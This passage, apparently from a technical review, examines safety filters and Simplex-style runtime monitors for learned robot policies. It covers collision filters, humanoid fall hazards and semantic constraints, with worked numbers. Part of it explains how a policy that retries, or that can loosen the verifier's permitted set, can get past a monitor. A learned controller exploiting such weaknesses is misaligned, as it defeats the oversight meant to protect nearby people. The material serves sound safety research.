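Two filters from September 2026 cover more of the robot. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter represents the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and follows the obstacle by tracking small patches of the camera image. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter maps occupied space, so it doesn't need to identify the obstacle. It solves Poisson's equation on the map to get a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. This function serves as $h$ for hundreds of points across the arm and whatever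 it is holding. On SafeLIBERO, this second filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%.

### Why collisions remain

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand in AEGIS cannot hit the obstacle if the vision-language model names the right object and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. They attribute the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions. The model may name the wrong object, the detector may mark the wrong region, or discarding outlying points may leave an ellipsoid too small. The theorem does not cover collisions with the rest of the arm.

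Naming errors are probably not the main cause of collisions, since AEGIS collided in 27% of Wilkinson and colleagues' runs even with the correct name. But these errors can be systematic. In one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the vision-language model produced the same plausible but wrong phrase in six of 624 runs, and the filter guarded the wrong object each time.

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how much imperfect perception contributes to collisions by replacing parts of it with the simulator's exact values. With an obstacle that moved 30 cm at 5 cm/s, the collision rate was 46% without a filter, 30% when the filter used only the obstacle's starting position, and 22% with the complete system. With the obstacle's exact shape and motion, the rate was 18%, so better perception alone would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper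 arm, approximated how the forearm moves, and had no term for the obstacle's speed.

The way the benchmark counts collisions explains some of the rest. It counts a run as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, even if the robot pushed another object against it. With Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, fewer than half of the collisions involved recorded contact between the robot and the obstacle. If only collisions with recorded contact are counted, the rate over all six patterns of motion fell from 54% without the filter to 13% with it.

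Representing held objects also helps prevent collisions. When Wilkinson and colleagues removed the points that represent the held object, the share of runs without a collision fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. They name three causes of the remaining collisions but do not say how much each contributes. The sensors never detect some obstacles, and held objects can slip in the gripper. The third cause is specific to simulation, where the simulator calculates contact from simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible objects. The filter relies on the arm following its commanded speed, but an arm that touches one of these shapes may stop doing so and then drift into the object itself.

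There is little evidence from real robots. Agarwal and Raghunathan's small tabletop arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the contact rate with the filter is 4% to 46%. Wilkinson and colleagues show a Franka arm placing a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The calculated $h$ stayed positive throughout, but they do not report a collision rate for the real arm.

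### When a safe command confuses the policy

A filter can prevent a collision and still make the task fail. Hu and colleagues observed robots that avoided the obstacle but then behaved erratically. The filter had moved the hand to heights or sideways positions that were rare or absent in the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues call this a safety-induced distribution shift. The training demonstrations were recorded without a filter, so they rarely show how to continue from the positions where a filter leaves the hand.

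Action chunks add to the problem. Suppose a chunk moves the hand 10 cm to the right in ten steps and then closes the gripper around a cup. If the filter blocks 3 cm of this motion, the rest of the chunk still runs as planned and the gripper closes 3 cm to the left of the cup. The policy cannot correct the error until it computes the next chunk. Agarwal and Raghunathan say that this limits recovery. In the tests with still obstacles, the share of runs that avoided a collision but did not complete the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with the hand, wrist and forearm guarded.

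In other cases the policy and the filter conflict. On one group of SafeLIBERO tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered task success from 49.5% to 39.0%. After the filter pushed the arm off its path, the policy sometimes commanded the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. The robot then makes no progress, although the filter is working correctly. Under the separation argument this failure is acceptable, but a developer whose robot keeps getting stuck has a reason to weaken the filter.

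### Filtering the output or constraining generation

One remedy is to apply the constraints while the policy is still computing its actions. π0.5 computes each chunk in ten refining steps, by a method called flow matching. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, add a check after each step. The software adds up the ten planned movements to predict the hand's path and tests the barrier between each pair of successive positions:

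$$h_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{j-1}, \qquad j = 1, \ldots, 10$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.9, one action can use at most 90% of the remaining clearance. If the path breaks this rule anywhere, an optimiser finds the smallest change to the whole chunk that satisfies the rule. The network continues refining from the corrected chunk and can adjust the later actions to fit the detour. The robot also begins to turn earlier, because a predicted collision at the tenth action can change the first action.

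On SafeLIBERO, 82.8% of runs were free of collisions and 81.6% succeeded. The paper reports improvements of 6.3% and 19.8% over AEGIS, but these are relative gains, equal to about 5 and 13.5 percentage points. Success rose most on the longest tasks, from 43.75% with AEGIS to 76.75%. This fits the explanation that repeated corrections push the policy further from its training data.

The comparison favours the new method, however, because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS, whose published figures they used, had to find obstacles with cameras. Better information could explain the whole gain in avoidance, but it is less likely to explain the gain in long tasks, where avoidance differed by only about three points.

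The table lists the SafeLIBERO results for stationary obstacles. The teams counted collisions and successes differently, so the change within a row is more informative than the difference between rows. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over the first two levels.

| Filter | Source of obstacle positions | Parts guarded | Runs without collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | Cameras, once | Hand | 19% → 78% | 51% → 68% |
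| Attention-guided (Park and colleagues) | Cameras, every step | Hand | 18% → 73% | 56% → 69% |
| Five ellipsoids (Agarwal and Raghunathan) | Cameras, every five steps | Hand, wrist, forearm | 17% → 73% | 60% → 60% |
| Poisson map (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Map of the whole scene | Whole arm and held object | 23% → 91% | 49% → 56% |
| Constrained flow matching (English and colleagues) | Simulator | Hand | 19% → 83% | 51% → 82% |

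For a safety case, an output filter has clear advantages over constrained generation. It works with any policy that sends suitable commands, can run on its own processor, and can use a new measurement for every command. Wilkinson and colleagues run their filter 150 times a second on the real arm and argue that a check on whole chunks responds too slowly when something enters the workspace. Constrained generation works only with policies that refine their actions in steps, and it runs inside the program whose errors it is meant to contain. *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* modifies the refining process instead of filtering the result, so it has the same limitations.

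A developer could combine the two methods by constraining generation so that the policy plans a sensible detour, and keeping an independent filter for anything the plan misses. The safety case would then depend only on the filter, so the developer could change how the policy generates actions without redoing the safety case. The filter should also intervene less often, which would keep the policy closer to its training data. None of the five systems in the table combines the two methods.

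Even the best of these filters is far less reliable than a safety function needs to be. Wilkinson and colleagues' robot collided in about 9% of runs, and even if none of the 1,600 runs had ended in a collision, that would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.2% per run. The quadratic program does not depend on the policy, but the perception that supplies its constraints usually includes learned models, whose errors an engineer cannot bound from equations. A filter can greatly reduce the number of broken glasses, but protecting people still depends on the speed and force limits below it. Those limits must also apply to the filter's output, because a mistaken obstacle position can make the filter command a sudden retreat into someone standing behind the arm.

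## Fallback controllers and robots that cannot safely stop

A safety filter cannot help when no available command satisfies its constraints. The Simplex architecture switches control from the learned policy to a simpler, verified fallback controller before that can happen. A monitor triggers the switch when it classifies the policy's command as unsafe. This works only if the fourth premise of the separation argument holds, which is that a safe action is always available and the system can detect when it is needed. Stopping is usually the safe action for a cart or a fixed arm, but a two-legged robot falls over if it switches off its motors.

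### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to test and update controllers on running machines without endangering them. An untrusted high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a verified fallback controller when necessary. In 2001 Lui Sha, who had helped develop the architecture, described its principle as using simplicity to control complexity.

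*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast program may be too complex to verify, so it is paired with a slow one that is easy to prove correct. A checker confirms that the fast program's output contains the same items in the right order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

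Motor commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say what the correct command would have been. Sha's solution is to check the state the command leads to. The monitor accepts a command, right or wrong, if the simple controller could still take over afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

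In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define a state as recoverable if the fallback controller can take over from it and keep the system safe forever. A state is a switching state if the untrusted controller could take the system out of the set of recoverable states before the next check. At each check, the monitor computes every state that the system could reach by the next check. It leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if none of these states is unsafe and every state the system could be in at the next check is recoverable.

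The safety proof is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state, and each check it passes guarantees that it will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. If it fails a check, the fallback controller takes over from a state that the previous check guaranteed to be recoverable.

### The switching rule for a cart

Suppose a cart drives toward a wall at 1 m/s. It can accelerate and brake at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 50 ms. The fallback controller only brakes. The cart needs a distance of $v^2/4$ to stop from a speed $v$, so at 1 m/s it is recoverable if it is at least 0.25 m from the wall.

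Waiting until 0.25 m would be too late. The monitor might find the cart at 0.26 m, let the policy continue, and find it beyond recovery 50 ms later. In the worst case the policy accelerates for the whole period, so the cart covers

$$1 \cdot 0.05 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.05^2 = 0.0525\ \text{m}$$

and reaches 1.1 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another $1.1^2/4 = 0.3025$ m. The policy may therefore keep control for another period only if at least 0.355 m is left. If a check finds less, the monitor must switch immediately.

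This distance is the same for every policy because it is calculated for the worst command the motors can carry out. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor can be less strict if it reads the policy's command before the cart executes it. The monitor must be stricter if the brakes are slow.

| What happens after the check | Distance needed at 1 m/s |
|---|---|
| The policy brakes | 0.25 m |
| The policy holds the speed for 50 ms | 0.30 m |
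| The policy accelerates for 50 ms | 0.355 m |
| The policy accelerates for 50 ms, and the brakes respond another 50 ms late | 0.47 m |

The guarantee depends on the cart braking at 2 m/s². If a wet floor limits braking to 1 m/s², a cart that the monitor hands to the fallback controller at 1.1 m/s, 0.3025 m from the wall, hits the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended the architecture to handle some physical failures as well as software faults, by adding a second monitor that tracks the uncertainty in the system and a more robust fallback controller.

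A clearance of 0.355 m is also only enough if the wall does not move. If a person walks toward the cart at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.96 m in the 0.6 seconds between the check and the cart stopping, so the cart needs 1.3 m. The conventional design requires the forbidden region to be specified in advance, so an engineer has to account for such movement when defining it.

Finding the recoverable set is easy for a cart because its state consists of two numbers. Yang and colleagues' worked examples, a water tank and a car approaching a stop sign, have one and two continuous variables. A seven-joint arm has 14, and a humanoid with 30 joints has 72, counting the position, orientation and motion of its body. The work of exploring every reachable state tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. For complicated robots, engineers therefore use a smaller set that they can prove to be recoverable,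 so the monitor takes control from the policy more often than necessary.

The definition also sets no limit on how long a recovery may take. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods for designing fallback controllers because these methods include no deadline for bringing the system back on course.

### Simplex around learned controllers

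*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applied Simplex to neural networks that control an inverted pendulum and a small rover. For each machine, one computer ran two isolated operating systems. The network ran on the untrusted one, and the monitor and fallback controller ran on the other, which alone had access to the motors. This isolation meets one of Sha's requirements, that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple software.

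The pendulum's state is a vector $x$ of two angles and two speeds. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, $x^{\top}Px < 1$, where the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. The monitor switched to the fallback controller when $x^{\top}Px$ reached 1, and back to the network only when it had fallen below 0.1, so that control did not switch rapidly between the two. In one test, a push led the network to drive the pendulum toward instability, and the fallback controller stabilized it.

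This monitor checked only the pendulum's current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They omitted the prediction because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was a conservative estimate, and leaving it out never caused a problem in their experiments. They also varied the model by 5% and found no unrecoverable state among the points they sampled on the ellipsoid's boundary, but they note that this proves nothing about the points in between.

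For the rover, the team defined three zones by distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and stopped the rover in the inner one. These zones kept the rover from hitting a wall that it approached at nearly its top speed of 3 m/s. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle of the laser scanner. The team made the zones narrower at the sides, because wider ones would have stopped the rover too often in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network's last layer cannot output more than 1 m/s. The safety of the side zones therefore depends on the policy, and a developer who installs a network with a larger output range has to check them again.

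*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the model behind the monitor. The paper's delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of a path along a sidewalk. Its fallback is a conventional path-following controller with two settings, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that usually recovers sooner. The team computed in advance which states each setting can recover from, separately for each range of path curvature. This took about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop, although the state has only two variables, the robot's distance from the path and its heading error.

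Every 50 ms, the monitor predicts where the policy's command will take the robot. The team tested it by reversing the steering for a few seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the monitor, predicting one period ahead was enough to keep the robot within the 1 m limit, and it never strayed more than 0.98 m. With the same monitor, the robot strayed up to 3.3 m in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip, and up to 11.4 m in real-world tests. When the monitor predicted ten periods ahead, the real robot exceeded the limit three times in 129 interventions. With 15 periods, it never did in 70 interventions, but at 95% confidence that rules out only failure rates above about 4%.

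The team then applied the monitor to a network trained by behaviour cloning to imitate a human driver's recorded commands. They set the monitor to predict 12 periods ahead, between the value that had failed and the one that had worked. In three runs on an outdoor track, the fallback controller took over three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of the track.

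A longer prediction gives the monitor a safety margin, but the team found the right length by trial on one robot. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip and motor delays in the advance calculation, so that the margin would follow from a proof. Until somebody does this, a heavier load or a wet sidewalk could require a new round of tests.

### When is safety independent of the policy?

Classical Simplex assumes that the policy proposes one command per check. Some learned systems instead generate many candidates and execute one that passes, or try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask when the safety guarantee still holds regardless of the command generator, their term for whatever proposes the commands. The paper is a draft, marked version 0.5, that has not yet been through peer review.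 It calls a command viable if the robot stays safe while executing it and the fallback remains usable afterwards. Independence then rests on three conditions:

1. Before each decision, the verifier computes a set of commands that it certifies as viable. There is a known limit on the probability that this set contains even one command that is not.
2. The robot executes a proposal only if it is in the set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. The generator has no other route to the motors and cannot loosen the set.
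3. The fallback has a design-time certificate, which means that it keeps the robot safe whenever all the earlier sets were correct, apart from a small residual risk $\eta$.

If $\bar\alpha_t$ is the limit on the probability of a faulty set at step $t$, then for every possible generator

$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \sum_t \bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

This includes an adversarial generator that knows the verifier's mistakes, so developers could replace the policy without redoing the safety case.

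According to Wan and colleagues, a widely used pattern violates the first condition. In this pattern, the verifier tests each candidate separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one with probability $\alpha$. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ unsafe candidates passes is $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. With $\alpha$ at 5%, that is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. Retrying is enough to cause this, even if the policy is not malicious. Retrying does no harm if the errors always coincide, but a developer would have to show that they do.

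A cart that can veer left or right while people stand on both sides, with braking as the fallback, illustrates the proof. Suppose the verifier misses the person on the left in 1% of cases and the person on the right in another 1%, and never misses both at once. The certified set then contains one unsafe command in 2% of cases and is empty in the rest. A policy that always proposes left hits someone 1% of the time. A policy that proposes left and, if rejected, then proposes right hits someone 2% of the time. No policy can hit someone more often, because the cart brakes whenever the set is empty. The highest possible collision probability therefore equals the probability of a faulty set, as the theorem states, and is twice the error rate for either command alone.

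The argument also extends from one decision to many, since a violation requires either a faulty set at some point or a failure of the certificate. But the probabilities of a faulty set add up across decisions, so each must be very small. A monitor that runs 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour. Staying below $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, the figure on the Franka data sheet, would require each set to have a probability of at most about $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ of being faulty. Wan and colleagues offer an alternative in which an engineer sets a single bound on the probability that the true state ever lies outside the estimated range during the whole period of operation, then derives each set from that range by fixed rules that add no error.

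The theorem follows mostly from its conditions, and the difficult engineering is in meeting them. It assumes a working fallback but provides no method for building one. It also requires that the generator cannot loosen the set of permitted commands, which excludes some current designs. The attention-guided filter from the previous section exempts whatever object the policy appears to be reaching for, so the policy can enlarge that set. At a trade fair in Chicago in 2026, Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint quotes Amit Goel, a senior director at the company, as saying that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Under Wan and colleagues' condition, this communication is harmless only if no message from the policy can make the safety software permit more commands.

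A second theorem in the draft concerns the other half of premise 4, whether the system can tell when a safe action is needed. Take two situations, and a command that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the verifier refuses the command where it is safe, and $\bar\alpha$ the risk of a faulty set where it is unsafe. Let $\delta$ measure how well the sensors distinguish the situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

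$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \;\ge\; 1$$

If a cart's sensors give the same readings for an open doorway and a closed glass door, $\delta$ is 0. A verifier that lets the cart through 95% of open doorways will also let it drive into at least 95% of closed glass doors. Cutting that to 1% would require sensors with a $\delta$ of at least 0.94. Better verifier software cannot remove this limit. The designer can add a sensor that detects glass, or make the cart approach every doorway so slowly that hitting a door does no harm.

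### Stopping with and without power

In the cart example the fallback is a stop, and so is the usual response of industrial safety equipment. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

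An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. This suits a typical industrial arm, because springs close its brakes and lock the joints when the power fails. A category 2 stop lets the arm resume work quickly, but the motors have to keep holding it still.

None of the three stop categories is simple for a humanoid. After a category 0 stop, it falls. A category 1 stop would first have to bring it into a posture that needs no power, such as sitting or lying down, which takes time, working legs and free space. In a category 2 stop, the robot remains standing, but its controller must keep measuring and correcting its balance, so a software fault, a failed knee motor or an empty battery can make the stop fail. The balance controller then becomes part of a safety function, although it may be among the most complex programs on the robot and may itself be a learned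 policy.

When an 80 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, the energy released is

$$E = mgh = 80 \cdot 9.81 \cdot 0.7 \approx 550\ \text{J}$$

An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg has 2 joules of kinetic energy when it moves at 1 m/s. The robot's fall releases about 275 times as much, and all of it comes from gravity, so limiting motor torque or commanded speed does not reduce it. If the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.7 m tall, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. The robot remains dangerous after the impact because it weighs 785 newtons, and a fifth of that weight resting on someone's chest would exceed the 140-newton limit for sustained contact. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told The Wall Street Journal that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you".

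### Where the next step has to land

Whether a standing robot can avoid a fall depends on its capture point, the place on the floor where it would have to put its foot to come to rest above it. The usual model treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height $z$ on a massless leg. If $x$ is the horizontal position of the mass and $p$ the point where the foot presses on the floor, gravity pushes the mass away from the foot:

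$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{z}\,(x-p)$$

The motion ends exactly above the foot only if $\tfrac12 v^2 = \tfrac{g}{2z}(x-p)^2$ while the mass is moving toward the foot. Solving for $p$ gives the capture point:

$$p = x + v\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}}$$

For a centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, the square root is 0.30 seconds. A robot that moves forward at 0.3 m/s has its capture point 9 cm ahead of its centre of mass. If its foot reaches 12 cm ahead, it can stay upright by pressing on its toes. A push of 400 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds would accelerate a stationary 80 kg robot to 1 m/s. Its capture point would then be 30 cm ahead, beyond the end of the foot, and the robot would have to take a step.

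While the robot lifts its foot, the distance from the point of support to the capture point grows by a factor of 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. If the robot presses on its toes and takes 0.4 seconds to step, the capture point has moved from 30 to 81 cm by the time the foot lands, close to the longest step that legs of this size can take. The model leaves out arm movements, leg mass and uneven ground, but a better model would not change the conclusion that recovery needs both a quick step and free floor in the right place.

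The recoverable set of a humanoid therefore depends on the furniture and the people around it. The same push in the same posture may be harmless in an empty hall and cause a fall beside an open dishwasher. If a child is sitting where the foot has to go, the robot can step on the child or fall. A monitor could continuously check that the floor around the capture point is clear and slow the robot when it is not, but the monitor would depend on perception and be subject to the same errors that limit the safety filters.

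A fixed arm can stop, retract or go slack when it detects contact, but a humanoid that reacts the same way may lose its balance. Pulling a hand back quickly, for example, pushes the body forward, possibly toward the person the hand has just hit. Vorndamme, Schappler and Haddadin (2017), in *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids*, point out that keeping a humanoid stable during this reaction requires careful design and accurate information about the contact. Their method, evaluated in simulation on the Atlas humanoid, uses momentum observers to estimate where and how hard something is touching the robot.

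### Falling on purpose

A robot that cannot avoid falling can still influence where it lands. The German company Neura Robotics makes an 80 kg two-legged robot called 4NE1. The company's founder, David Reger, told The Wall Street Journal that the robot tries to regain its balance when it detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee, and that if it cannot, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

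A collapse of this kind releases the same 550 joules but puts fewer people at risk. A robot 1.7 m tall that topples stiffly can hit anything within a circle of about 9 m². If it folds up within half a metre of where it stood, the area is less than a tenth of that, though a toddler or a dog at its feet would still be underneath. The joints can also absorb part of the energy. Some of this absorption needs no power, because an electric motor resists being turned when a switch connects its windings to each other. If the battery died, the robot would then sag slowly instead of falling freely. The newspaper gives no test results for the Neura robot.

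Researchers have also used simulation to train policies that control how a humanoid falls, for example by bending its knees or putting out its arms. Much of this work aims to protect the robot's own head, joints and electronics, which does not necessarily protect people. If the training rewards soft landings and the simulation contains no people, the policy does not learn that landing on a person is worse than landing on the floor.

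A learned fall policy is a fallback controller, so the separation argument requires somebody to verify it. Proofs like those by Jäger and colleagues took over an hour and a half for two variables, while a falling humanoid has dozens, and its contacts can't be predicted exactly. That leaves testing, which is more practical for a fallback than for a task policy because the fallback acts rarely. Suppose a robot loses its balance once in 100 hours, and someone is within reach in one case out of ten. To keep dangerous failures below $10^{-7}$ per hour, the fall policy may fail at most once in 10,000 such falls. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 falls without a failure, compared with 30 million hours of operation for a task policy.

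Dropping an 80 kg robot 30,000 times is impractical, so most of these falls would have to be simulated, and the evidence would depend on how well the simulator models impacts. The task policy also determines the robot's posture when a fall begins. If the robot learns to reach into high cupboards with a heavy pan, its falls will start from positions that the earlier tests did not include. A developer who replaces the task policy can keep the fall policy unchanged, but would have to show that the tests still cover the new starting positions or add a monitor that keeps the robot out of untested ones.

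Accidents could eventually provide evidence on how well stops and fallbacks work, but the best-known incidents of 2026 do not yet. The Wall Street Journal mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China, but gives no cause for either. The cause could have been a faulty policy, an operator's mistake or a stop that came too late, and each would need a different remedy, so neither incident can support a claim about any one layer. Humanoid makers told the Journal that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid.

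### Robots that have a safe action

Premise 4 holds best for machines that are stable without power. A cart with spring-closed brakes can stop from every state that its monitor allows, and an engineer can calculate its stopping distance whatever policy controls it. The same is true of most fixed arms, except when the arm has trapped someone. Even on these machines, the monitor can respond only to conditions that its sensors can distinguish.

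Some makers have replaced legs with wheels to avoid falls. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, mounts long arms on a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told The Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall". This is plausible for ordinary driving. If the centre of mass is 0.4 m high and 0.25 m from the edge of the wheelbase, the robot tips only when it brakes harder than 6 m/s². If raised arms and a load lift the centre of mass to 0.8 m, the threshold drops to 3 m/s², so the braking limit has to account for the highest load the policy might lift. Stairs and ramps need separate protection.

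In many ordinary situations, a two-legged robot has no action that is safe regardless of who is standing nearby, and cutting the power can make matters worse. A controlled collapse can reduce the harm, and an expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is working on a standard for robots that can lose their balance. For now, the reliable protection is keeping people at a distance. A robot 1.7 m tall that falls after a failed step of 0.8 m can hit someone 2.5 m from where it stood, and few kitchens have that much room. Agility, an American manufacturer, keeps its humanoids at an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage.

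## Hazards that limits on force and motion do not cover

The fifth premise of the separation argument is that engineers can express every hazard that matters as a limit on force or motion. If that is false, a robot can stay within all its limits and still injure someone. Keeping people at a distance protects them from a falling humanoid, but a household robot has to come within arm's reach to hand somebody a cup, and the object it holds can be more dangerous than its own body.

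The premise is false in general. A limit on force and motion checks only the robot's own readings, such as joint angles, speeds and torques. Handing a patient the right tablet can produce the same readings as handing over the wrong one, so any such limit must allow both or forbid both. In the inequality from the previous section, δ is 0 for these two situations, and only information from outside the arm can raise it.

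### Slow, gentle and dangerous

In each of these cases, the robot respects every mechanical limit.

| Case | What the lower layers register | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A slow arm holds a knife | A light load and a push within the force cap | Knowledge of the held object |
| The robot carries water over a laptop | A 0.3 kg load on a clear path | Knowledge of the held object and of what is below it |
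| The robot pours hot tea beside a child | A slow turn of the wrist | Knowledge of the person |
| The robot hands over the wrong medicine | A load of a few grams and a gentle release | Knowledge of the task |
| The robot closes a door on an exit | A steady push of 20 newtons | Knowledge of what a sequence of steps leads to |

The knife defeats the force cap because injury depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. The 50-newton cap from earlier examples, acting on a blade tip of 1 mm², gives

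$$\frac{50\ \text{N}}{1\ \text{mm}^2} = 50\ \text{MPa}$$

The pressure limits for blunt contact with collaborative robots are a few megapascals, depending on the body part. With a force cap of 50 newtons, a pad of 1 cm² would exert only 0.5 MPa. To keep the pressure under a blade tip of 1 mm² to 3 MPa, an engineer would have to lower the cap to 3 newtons, which is too little for most cutting. Moving the blade slowly does not solve the problem either, because if the controller keeps pushing with 50 newtons, the motors add a joule of energy for every 2 cm the blade advances.

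The harmful energy in hot tea is thermal rather than mechanical. In cooling from 80 °C to skin temperature, 200 g of tea gives off about 39 kilojoules, roughly 300,000 times the kinetic energy of a 4 kg hand moving at 0.25 m/s. Once the tea leaves the pot, gravity moves it, so the arm's speed limit does not apply to the tea.

Collision filters do not account for how dangerous a held object is. The filter that Wilkinson and colleagues built can keep a held knife from touching an obstacle, but it would treat a wooden spoon of the same shape the same way.

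### Turning a rule in words into a forbidden region

According to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into machines because the laws are in English. A semantic constraint, such as "no liquid above a laptop", presents the same problem because it depends on what objects are as well as where they are. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, translate such rules into geometry:

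1. Software combines 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images into a three-dimensional map, separates the objects and gives each one a label.
2. A large language model, GPT-4o, receives a description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one object in the scene. It answers whether a given spatial relationship between the two, such as "above", "under" or "around", is unsafe. Further questions cover whether the robot needs extra caution near the object and whether it may rotate what it holds.
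3. For "above", the software copies the points that make up the laptop, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. The result is a column of forbidden space over the laptop.
4. A safety filter based on control barrier functions, running 45 times a second, keeps the gripper out of the column.

For a single column, a simplified version of the shape gives the barrier

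$$h = \left|\frac{x}{a_x}\right|^{n} + \left|\frac{y}{a_y}\right|^{n} + \left|\frac{z}{a_z}\right|^{n} - 1$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the gripper's distances from the column's centre, the $a$ values are its half-widths, and a larger $n$ makes it more like a box. With a half-width of 18 cm and $n = 8$, a gripper 20 cm to the side of the centre has $h = 1.3$ and is allowed. At 15 cm, $h$ is −0.8 and the gripper is inside the forbidden column. If the robot puts down the cup and picks up a dry sponge, the software removes the column.

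The column needs a margin because spilled water keeps moving sideways as it falls. Water spilled from a cup moving at 0.25 m/s, 30 cm above the table, lands about 6 cm further on. Keeping the cup upright matters too, but Brunke and colleagues penalize tilting in the filter's objective instead of forbidding it with a hard constraint, so that the filter is less likely to find no permitted command.

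### Tests on robots

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm steered by a person, with 40 runs for each version. The geometry-only version prevented collisions but not semantic violations. The cup of water was in violation for 65% of the time steps in a scene with books and 42% in a scene with a laptop and books, and a knife near balloons was in violation for 31%. With the semantic filter, the rate was 0% in every scene. The team also tested the filter with learned policies on five kitchen tasks, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

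The zero violations show only that the filter enforced the rules it had. A hazard that the language model overlooked would not count as a violation. The team separately compared the model's rules with a set of more than 50 correct constraints. When asked about one pair of objects at a time, the model found 99% of these constraints, but only 60% of the rules it proposed were correct. When asked for all the rules at once, it found 78% of the constraints, and 29% of its proposed rules were correct. Even the better result may be optimistic, because the team adjusted the final prompt until it reached the desired accuracy on its validation data. The scenes were also static, and the filter received the shape of the held object in advance.

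The later *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) combines semantic rules with a VLA that controls two arms. It represents hands and objects as a graph of relations, which the VLA uses to choose an arm and a motion. Over 18 tasks, the paper reports average success rates of 40.8% for the base model, 69.2% for the graph-based model with a geometric filter, and 94.4% with a semantic filter. For picking up an object near a laptop, success rose from 34% with the geometric filter to 93% with the semantic one.

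All eight rows of the constraint-violation table in the preprint by Gu and colleagues match the table by Brunke and colleagues to the last digit, including the standard deviations, although the preprint lists different objects and robots. Two separate experiments would almost certainly not produce identical figures, so the table is not independent evidence that semantic filters work. The success rates also deserve little weight until someone explains the match or repeats the experiment.

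### Tests on text and images

Most evidence about physical common sense comes from tests without a robot. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series is the best-known example. Its second version, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), includes 319 written scenarios and 287 short generated videos based on reports from American hospital emergency departments. One report describes a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. Another 164 generated images test whether a model respects a robot's stated limits.

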